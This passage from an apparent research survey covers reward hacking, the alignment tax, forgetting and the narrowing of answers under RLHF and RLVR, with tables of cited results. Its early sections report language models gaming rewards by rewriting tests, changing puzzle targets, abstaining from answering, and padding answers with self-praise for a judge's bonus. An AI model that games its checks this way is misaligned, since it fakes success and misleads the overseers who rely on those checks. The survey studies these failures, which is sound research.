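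Sahoo and Shenk call the behaviour strategic abstention and prove that never answering is optimal under a score like theirs. Their proof mainly establishes that the score does not depend on whether a response contains an answer. The token limit created a conflict between answering and scoring well, because the score kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. The conflict was tiny. With the weights they used, replacing the two words of the answer line with other text adds about 0.01 points, while the average score rose by about 2.2 points during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem describes the same pattern, in which an unscored attribute falls to its minimum even if this barely raises the proxy.

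It is still unclear whether the model learned to avoid answering or just reached the length limit before it could answer, and Sahoo and Shenk made only one training run. Testing the same trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. If the limit was the cause, a developer could avoid the problem by asking for the answer first. In the rubric experiment by Yang and colleagues, the padded answers to science questions also reached their length limit, so the limit may have contributed to that fall too.

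### When cheating replaces correct answers

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so cheating can become more common only if other answers become rarer. The effect on true performance depends on which answers cheating replaces.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied this with a number puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test or changing the target. Training rewarded passing the test and correct formatting. The researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

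Under reinforcement learning alone, two of the eight models learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they could have used the same loophole. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini, and roughly 1.2% of these solutions were cheats. After this, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat 80–90% of the time during reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

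When cheating began, the true reward leveled off in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two models that had cheated without the fine-tuning. It dropped in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

Whether the true reward holds steady or falls can depend on when the model decides to cheat. Suppose an honest attempt solves 60% of puzzles and a cheat always passes the test. If the model cheats only after an honest attempt has failed, cheats replace only wrong answers, so the pass rate can climb to 100% while the true reward stays at 60%. If the model decides whether to cheat before it tries, cheats also replace correct answers. Training favors cheating because it passes more often than honest work, and once the model cheats 90% of the time, the true reward has fallen to 6%.

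Khalifa and colleagues' results for two of the models fit this account. Qwen2.5-3B cheated by changing the target. In a sample response, it tried several combinations, then set the target to a number it had reached. Its final cheating rate was about 61%. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test so that anything would pass. Its final cheating rate was 96%, so it solved at most 4% of the puzzles. The two models also differ in size and earlier training, so the comparison does not show that the way of cheating caused the difference.

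Khalifa and colleagues conclude that cheating competes with genuine reasoning and displaces it. The timing alone would be weak evidence for this, but their interventions support it. When they removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. Penalizing cheats during training also let the true reward recover. The drop therefore did not come from a limit on what the model could learn.

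But suppressing the cheats was not always enough. When the researchers added a strict warning against editing the test to every training prompt, cheating became rare, but the true reward fell to zero. A milder warning left the true reward near 40%. If cheating had done harm only by taking probability from honest solutions, both warnings should have helped.

### When a bonus dilutes the training signal

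*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in which the researchers deliberately biased the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, each on either instruction following or health questions. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had the feature chosen for that run: particular words, a blessing, praise of itself or a particular format. In six runs the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the score without the bonus then fell or leveled off. In the other two, which rewarded blessings in instruction following and formatting in health answers, the model did not learn to use the feature, perhaps because it rarely produced such answers.

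A blessing takes up little room, so length is an unlikely explanation here. The bonus could instead weaken the training signal for quality. Suppose the quality scores in a group of answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the answers get the bonus regardless of quality. The standard deviation of the total is then about 0.27. Training divides by this figure, so a given difference in quality has only 37% of the effect it would have without the bonus. This dilution would slow improvement until every answer earned the bonus, but it would not make answers worse.

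Quality falls only if the rewarded feature tends to occur in worse answers, as self-praise apparently did. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, a self-praising answer's odds of succeeding at its task were 53% of those for other answers in instruction following, and 57% in health. For the other exploited features, this ratio ranged from 86% to 109%. The self-praise runs also ended with the lowest scores on the trained task. In the benchmark results, IFBench tests instruction following, HealthBench tests health answers, and the last two columns are general tests.

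| Training | IFBench or HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction following:** starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| **Health:** starting model | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
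| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

On the trained task, every model that exploited a bonus did worse than the model trained without one. All three trained on instruction following, and the self-praising one trained on health, also did worse than the starting model. The other two health models ended slightly above the starting model, so they lost only part of the possible gain from training.

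The general tests are harder to interpret. Arena-Hard scores moved in both directions, and the researchers suspect that its judge, also a language model, gives higher scores for some of the same features, so a steady score is weak evidence that the model lost nothing. WritingBench scores fell in every run, including the two without a bonus, from 4.5 to 4.4 in one and to 4.1 in the other. Exploiting the bonus cannot explain those two declines. They may instead reflect competition for the model's parameters, in which learning one task overwrites part of what the model learned for another.

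## Forgetting and the alignment tax

A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so training it on one task can make it worse at another, even when the score has no flaws. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* when the loss is severe. The *alignment tax* is the general ability a model loses when it is trained to be helpful, harmless or otherwise well behaved.

### Two tasks, two parameters

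Suppose a model has only two parameters, x and y, which both start at 0. Its losses on two tasks, where lower is better, are

loss A = ½(x − 1)²

loss B = ½(0.8y − 0.6x − 0.5)²

Loss A starts at 0.5 and loss B at 0.125. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and a training step on task A moves the parameters a small amount η against A's gradient, g_A. To a first approximation, that step changes loss B by

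−η · (g_A · g_B)

The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. At the start, g_A is (−1, 0) and g_B is (0.3, −0.4), so the product is −0.3 and the two gradients are 127 degrees apart. A small training step on task A therefore makes task B worse. If the angle were below 90 degrees, the step would improve B as well.

Training on A alone ends at x = 1 and y = 0, where loss A is zero but loss B has risen to 0.605, almost five times its starting value. More training on A cannot lower loss B, because A's gradient is now zero and loss A does not measure performance on B.

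In this example, the score for task A has no errors, and no limited resource forces a tradeoff between the tasks, since both losses are zero at x = 1 and y = 1.375. Training on A never reaches that point because it never changes y.

If the developer cares equally about both tasks, true performance still rises and then falls. The sum of the losses drops from 0.625 to 0.445 when x is about 0.51, then rises to 0.605.

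### Early measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave one of the first accounts of this trade-off in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found that modest interventions, such as prompting a model to be helpful and honest, did not reduce the performance of large models.

The losses were clearer after RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Training lowered scores on the reading comprehension benchmarks SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates that raised the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data greatly reduced these losses, and labelers liked the answers just as much. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size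 85% of the time.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, repeatedly trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its own best-of-n answers, selected by a reward model, and tracked its other abilities during training. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined throughout. Common-sense performance improved at first and then dropped, so even an ability that the reward model was not used to measure can rise and then fall. This would happen in the two-task example if the gradients began less than 90 degrees apart and later moved more than 90 degrees apart.

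### Learning from one's own answers

Forgetting depends heavily on how a model learns the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while the benchmark scores hardly changed, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning to similar accuracy on the new task lowered the benchmark scores much more.

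To find out why, the researchers used a problem small enough for hundreds of runs. They taught a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and to classify pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could be right in many different ways. When they plotted forgetting of the clothing task against the following quantity, averaged over digit images, every training method fell on the same curve:

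Σ p₀(y) · ln( p₀(y) / p(y) )

This is the KL divergence with the two models' roles exchanged, so it is averaged over the starting model's outputs. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL in the usual direction and 34% to 58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved. For the language models, the exchanged version accounted for 71%.

Longer training tends to increase both divergence and forgetting, so we would expect some correlation anyway. An intervention by Shenfeld and colleagues gives better evidence. They calculated which digit labels would make the network always right while changing its outputs as little as possible. A network trained on these labels with supervised learning forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so the size of the change in outputs seems to matter more than the training method. They also found that individual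 training steps that changed the outputs on digits more tended to point more directly toward higher loss on clothing, as in the two-parameter example. They acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why.

A short calculation illustrates why reinforcement learning changes the outputs less than supervised training does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, the trained model is always right, and its KL divergence from the starting model, KL(trained ‖ starting), is ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats. No model that is always right can be closer, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such model that the network can represent. A supervised example might be a correct answer that the starting model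 gave once in 1,000 attempts. A model that always gives that answer is 6.9 nats away.

### Where KL divergence stops predicting

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement. The supervised models imitated correct answers from a larger model.

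| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, number puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
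| Qwen 7B, number puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

But Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their models, tasks and methods was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. For their two smallest models, reinforcement learning always produced both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. The link was less consistent among supervised runs, which trained on either example answers from the larger model or correct answers the starting model had written. In four of the six comparisons between the two, the model that had moved further from its starting point had forgotten less.

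Part of the disagreement comes from pooling tasks with very different divergences, which reached 1,255 on the number puzzle but only 48 on general knowledge. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from just 100 examples. But pooling cannot explain the reversals within a single task. KL divergence is good evidence that a run of reinforcement learning will forget less than a supervised run, but it does not reliably rank supervised runs by how much they will forget.

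The runs on the starting model's own answers also fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory. Training on the starting model's correct answers should change it as little as possible, yet doing so for general knowledge lowered the two small models' scores on other tasks by 35 and 14 points. When the researchers had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. They conclude that the data must come from the current model rather than the starting one. A KL penalty does not explain the difference, because reinforcement learning without one did about as well, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

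RLHF also trains a model on its own answers, so these results suggest that forgetting contributes less to the declines under RLHF than supervised training would suggest. They do not rule forgetting out, because the losses in InstructGPT came from reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues' method also used fresh answers from the current model. Those projects changed how a model answers requests of every kind, whereas the newer experiments rewarded correct answers to one type of question. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the starting model did.

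### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples paired harmful requests with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought. Reasoning accuracy is averaged over three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the last column shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

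| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals erased more than the whole gain from reasoning training. The examples may have taught the model to think briefly about everything, including mathematics, in which case it could still have the ability to reason well. The table also shows that reasoning training had earlier damaged another skill, safe behaviour, more than tripling the rate of harmful answers.

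The tax was smaller in another 32-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Training on SafeChain reduced its accuracy on a science benchmark by only 1 point, compared with 7 points in the first model. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the data did less damage because they looked familiar to the model, since a related DeepSeek model had written them. SafeChain also improved safety less in this model, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm this.

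Newer methods try to avoid the tax by changing either the data or the training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) starts with a supervised warm-up, then uses RLVR on safety problems of moderate difficulty, which fits the evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

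### From no loss to thirty points

A single training run can leave one ability intact and ruin another. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on pairs of answers about companies' financial filings. In about two thirds of the pairs, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of roughly 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened version without the figures and dates. The other pairs contrasted correct and incorrect calls to a software tool. Yuan repeated the run with eight random seeds and tested the model on three tasks of 160 questions each.

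| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a company, section and date | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Write a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

The model separated preferred from rejected answers almost as well on new pairs as on the training pairs, so overfitting does not explain the damage. The objective also included a term that kept the preferred answers likely, but it protected only the kind of text in the training pairs. Training just 0.034% of the parameters, as Yuan did, also did little to help, which agrees with the finding that how far the parameters move is a poor predictor of forgetting.

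Overlap between the training data and the tested task explains only some of the differences. The training pairs had no examples of sorting queries or extraction, though at least half of the extraction questions shared a company and filing section with the pairs. Tool calls did have examples in the training pairs, and performance on them still got slightly worse. Yuan suggests that the differences depend on how far a task's format is from the favored style, since a bare category label is very different from a 200-word analysis. Three tasks are too few to test this.

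The damage was greatest around the middle of training. Accuracy at sorting queries had already dropped by 8.6 points after 20 steps, then fell to an average of 58.7% before partly recovering to 63.6% by the end. At the low point, the model was inventing labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2" in almost 20% of its answers. It later invented fewer labels but chose the wrong real category more and more often.

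Some apparent losses come from the scoring. Around the same point in the run, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching. Most of the answers marked wrong differed only in form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% once Yuan accepted these differences.

At the other extreme, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports no capability loss. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with conversations that rewarded honesty, caution, fairness and similar traits, and trained a comparison model on the ordinary mix alone with the same amount of computation. The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and matched or beat the comparison model on every capability test.

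| Test | Ordinary mix | With 5% beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software engineering are larger than chance would explain, while those in mathematics and instruction following are not. Ordinary conversation got slightly worse, with refusals rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare capabilities with the model before reinforcement learning, so they would also miss any alignment tax common to both models.

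The OpenAI and Yuan experiments differ in several ways that should matter, judging by earlier results. OpenAI's model learned from its own answers, while Yuan's learned from fixed pairs written by another model. The other 95% of OpenAI's data presumably kept exercising mathematics and coding, whereas Yuan's data contained nothing like the task on which performance fell most. Model size and data quality also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributes. It does show that training for good behaviour need not make a model less capable.

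### Mixing, averaging and projecting

The two-parameter example can be used to compare three remedies. *Data mixing* trains on both tasks at once. *Weight averaging* takes a point between the parameters before and after training. *Gradient projection* removes from each training step on A the part that lies along B's gradient. If u is a vector of length 1 in the direction of g_B, the step follows

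g_A − (g_A · u) u

instead of g_A, which leaves loss B unchanged to a first approximation.

| Procedure | x | y | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Training on A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.605 |
| Average of the two models above | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.320 |
| Training on A with projection | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Training on A and B together | 1 | 1.375 | 0 | 0 |

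Averaging keeps 75% of the improvement on A with 41% of the damage to B. In this example it does no better than stopping early, because training passes through the same halfway point, but it can do better in real networks. When Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on parameter changes and several other methods, averaging gave the best trade-off between reward and forgetting in nearly every case. They attribute this to the two models relying on partly different features, especially in the early layers, so that the average can use both sets. With a different ratio for each third of the layers, averaging raised one 7-billion-parameter chat model's win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. They acknowledge that some of the tax remained.

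Mixing is the only remedy in the table that improves B, but it requires suitable data. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much original training text as RLHF data, and this did worse than averaging on two of three types of benchmark. They point out that even the largest amount was only about 0.01% of the original text.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested projection on real models in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They used 100 to 200 examples of general data per ability to estimate the gradients to protect, and recalculated them regularly during training. The table gives their results for supervised safety training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures instruction following, SimpleQA measures factual recall, and AdvGLUE measures robustness to misleading changes in the input. Higher scores are better throughout.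 LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 77.6 |
| Safety data only | 90.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 69.5 |
| With weight averaging | 66.7 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 2.2 | 73.8 |
| With LoRA | 95.5 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 0.7 | 69.8 |
| With general data mixed in | 70.4 | 26.6 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 75.4 |
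| With projection | 87.4 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 3.6 | 69.7 |

Projection kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the instruction following and factual recall, but did almost nothing for robustness. Averaging lost about half the gain on StrongReject. Mixing in general data made instruction following worse than safety training alone did, so mixing helps only if the added examples use the abilities that safety training might weaken. Projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain safety training and just over 4 hours for mixing.

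Projection does not always fully restore what training removes. After supervised training followed by DPO, a Llama model's instruction-following score fell from 67.3 to 43.3, and projection raised it only to 57.7.

The method also protects only the abilities the developer thinks to include. When Sun and colleagues trained the Qwen model with DPO, its factual recall fell from 3.3 to 1.6. Protecting only the gradients computed from helpfulness data raised it to just 1.9, while adding truthfulness data restored it to 3.4. When they calculated the gradients once and never updated them, recall was 1.5, no better than without protection.

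## Narrowing of the range of answers

Forgetting damages tasks that the training data leave out, but training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives on the trained task itself, until it gives much the same answer every time. If that answer is good, this helps people who ask once. But when people ask many times and can check the answers, the model may solve fewer problems than it did before training.

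### Why reward concentrates probability

A model's average reward is Σ p(y) · r(y), where p(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward. Moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises this sum. Without a penalty, the sum is therefore highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the top, the model can stop using all but one of them without lowering its average reward.

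Ties are normal in RLVR, because every correct answer scores 1. Training then tends to favor the correct answer that is already most common, since the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. In the simplest form of the method, each answer has a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability, and the average update is

change in the logit of y = η · p(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

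where η is the step size. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, A and B, which the model uses 20% and 10% of the time, and treat all wrong answers as one. Following the updates gives these probabilities:

| Chance of solving the problem | Method A | Method B | Wrong answer | Ratio of A to B | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 77% | 60% | 17% | 23% | 3.5 | 0.95 |
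| 93% | 80% | 13% | 7% | 6.0 | 0.63 |
| 98% | 90% | 8% | 2% | 11.0 | 0.37 |

Method B earns full reward every time, but it becomes more common only while there are many wrong answers to replace, and then it declines. An ideal KL penalty would prevent this decline because it multiplies the probabilities of both correct methods by the same factor, which keeps their ratio at 2. Many RLVR experiments omit the penalty.

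*Entropy*, in the last column, measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(y) · ln p(y)

The entropy over whole answers is zero if the model always gives the same answer. For language models, researchers usually report the average entropy of the next token instead.

### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

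pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The average over a set of problems is the share that the model can be expected to solve in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. If training makes the model always solve one problem and never solve the other, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@64 falls to 50% because further attempts no longer help. The starting model has the higher pass rate when each model gets seven or more attempts. Here pass@1 is a proxy for the range of problems the model can solve, and training has raised it while halving that range.

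Whether this counts as a decline depends on how people use the model. A high pass@k is useful only if something, such as software tests or a proof checker, can pick out the correct answer. A student who asks for only one answer benefits from the change.

Perfect optimization would not cause this loss, because the highest possible pass@1 is 100%, which requires solving both problems every time. Something about how training searches for that maximum must therefore cause the model to stop solving the second problem.

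### Mode collapse under RLHF

*Mode collapse*, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few types of answer, was familiar from RLHF before RLVR became common. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). The models trained with RLHF did better on inputs unlike the training data, but their answers were much less varied.

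*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces part of the collapse to human raters, who tend to prefer text that sounds typical. Suppose their ratings add α · ln p₀(y) to an answer's quality, where p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality/β)

If α is twice β, the exponent on p₀ is 3, and two equally good answers that the starting model gave 60% and 40% of the time end up at 77% and 23%. Even an ideal KL penalty does not preserve the original ratio here, because the reward is higher for the more common answer. Rating answers one at a time would not reveal the loss of variety, because neither answer has become worse.

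### Fewer problems solved with many attempts

The dispute over RLVR began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

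They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through training on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH with GRPO, which compares each answer with the average of its group. The table gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Training steps | Training problems | 821 held-out problems | MATH500 (easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% → 67.2% | 10.2% → 69.1% | 34.5% → 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% → 66.3% | 25.1% → 68.3% | 74.4% → 97.2% |
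| 300 | 33.6% → 65.3% | 27.1% → 66.6% | 75.4% → 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% → 64.3% | 28.3% → 63.9% | 76.3% → 95.4% |

On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose 3.2 points over the last 300 steps, while pass@256 fell 4.4 points. In total, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, a loss of about 43 problems. On MATH500, pass@256 rose slightly and then fell below its starting level, though each change was only a few problems.

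The trained models solved few new problems to make up for the ones they lost. One starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model lost four that its starting model could solve and gained one.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, since a wrong argument may still end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to inflate pass@k in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

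Lower entropy explains only part of the gap. Making the trained model's sampling more random, until its entropy matched the starting model's, improved its pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the starting model's. Extra randomness spreads probability over many continuations and doesn't specifically restore the correct ones that training has made rare. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, contrary to what one would expect from the ideal penalty.

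Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and teaches it no fundamentally new reasoning. Their evidence for narrowing is stronger than their evidence for this broader claim. Models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared matched or slightly exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, so a fall is not inevitable, at least early in training. Part of their evidence that the reasoning was not new is a measurement, on only two problems, of how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's answers. They also leave open whether a model trained at much larger scale could overtake the starting model. In their experiments, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its starting model at every k, so the limit was not the size of the network.

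### Exchanging entropy for reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied how accuracy changes as entropy falls. They trained 11 starting models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without any measure to keep entropy up. Accuracy R on held-out problems followed

R = b − a · e^H

where a and b are constants for each model and dataset. The fit was good enough to predict the final accuracy of Qwen models from the first 36 steps, typically to within 2 points. When entropy runs out, H is zero and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

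Most of the trade of entropy for accuracy happens early in training. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Entropy fell even faster in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps.

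Cui and colleagues also derived what drives the drop. To a first approximation, an update changes the entropy of the next token by

−Cov( ln p(v), Δz(v) )

where p(v) is the probability of token v and Δz(v) is the change in its logit. Entropy falls when training strengthens tokens that are already likely, and rises when it strengthens rare ones. That is why entropy rises at first in the example with methods A and B, where the correct methods start out less likely than a wrong answer. In the real runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive because the likely tokens were usually the successful ones.

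This law describes a plateau, not a fall. A simple reason to expect a plateau under GRPO is that if all the sampled answers to a problem are the same, they all receive the same reward, none is above the group's average, and the problem causes no further change to the model. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports a more general version of this argument, in which entropy limits the size of the updates. But Cui and colleagues' law describes accuracy, and pass@k at large k can keep falling while accuracy stays level.

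If lost entropy causes the ceiling, preserving entropy should raise it. One of Cui and colleagues' methods, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the small share of tokens with the largest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their training code, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improved pass@k by adjusting the limits on how much one update can change a token's probability.

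These results do not mean that higher entropy is generally better. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six RLVR methods and found that entropy did not predict which would be most accurate. With one method, GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best. Among the smaller models, the most accurate on average had one of the lowest entropies.

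Their explanation is that total entropy combines several kinds of variety. For an answer Y that is right with probability p₊,

H(Y) = H(right or wrong) + p₊ · H(Y if right) + (1 − p₊) · H(Y if wrong)

Losing variety among wrong answers is usually harmless, but variety among right answers is worth keeping only if it consists of different methods, not different wordings of one method. In the example, the entropy over A and B alone falls from 0.64 to 0.29, equivalent to a drop from 1.9 equally common methods to 1.3. When Yu, Li and Wu grouped real solutions by strategy, the range of correct strategies shrank in every trained model for which they could measure it. They call the link between keeping more strategies and a higher pass@k exploratory, and trained each model only once.

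One of their runs collapsed, although its reward checked only the final answer. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its answers had begun to run to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt fails, the attempts in a group all score zero, which leaves almost no training signal. This explains why the model could not recover, but not what started the collapse.

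Entropy can also fall without much gain in accuracy. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, each on one graphics processor for less than a day. The entropy of Llama-3.2-1B dropped significantly, but its scores improved only on the easier MATH500, not on three sets of competition problems. For this model and one other, the competition scores before and after training agree to within 0.1 points on all nine measures. Fresh samples from a changed model would be expected to differ more, so the final test may not have used the trained weights properly.

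In the same experiments, a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 40.0% and its pass@16 from 62.5% to 70.0%. Sixteen attempts are too few to test for the reversal that Yue and colleagues found, but the result shows that single-attempt accuracy can rise without lowering the success rate over a moderate number of attempts.

### How solvable problems drop out

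Training can make a model lose the ability to solve problems it used to solve occasionally. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this to small samples. A training step typically draws eight answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, they all fail 92% of the time. Under GRPO, eight failures produce no update from that problem. Successes on easier problems still change the shared parameters, so the model may lose the rare solution before sampling it often enough for training to reinforce it.

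Zhou simplifies the result by assuming that training makes a problem certain if its initial success rate w is above some threshold and impossible if w is below it. The change in pass@k is then

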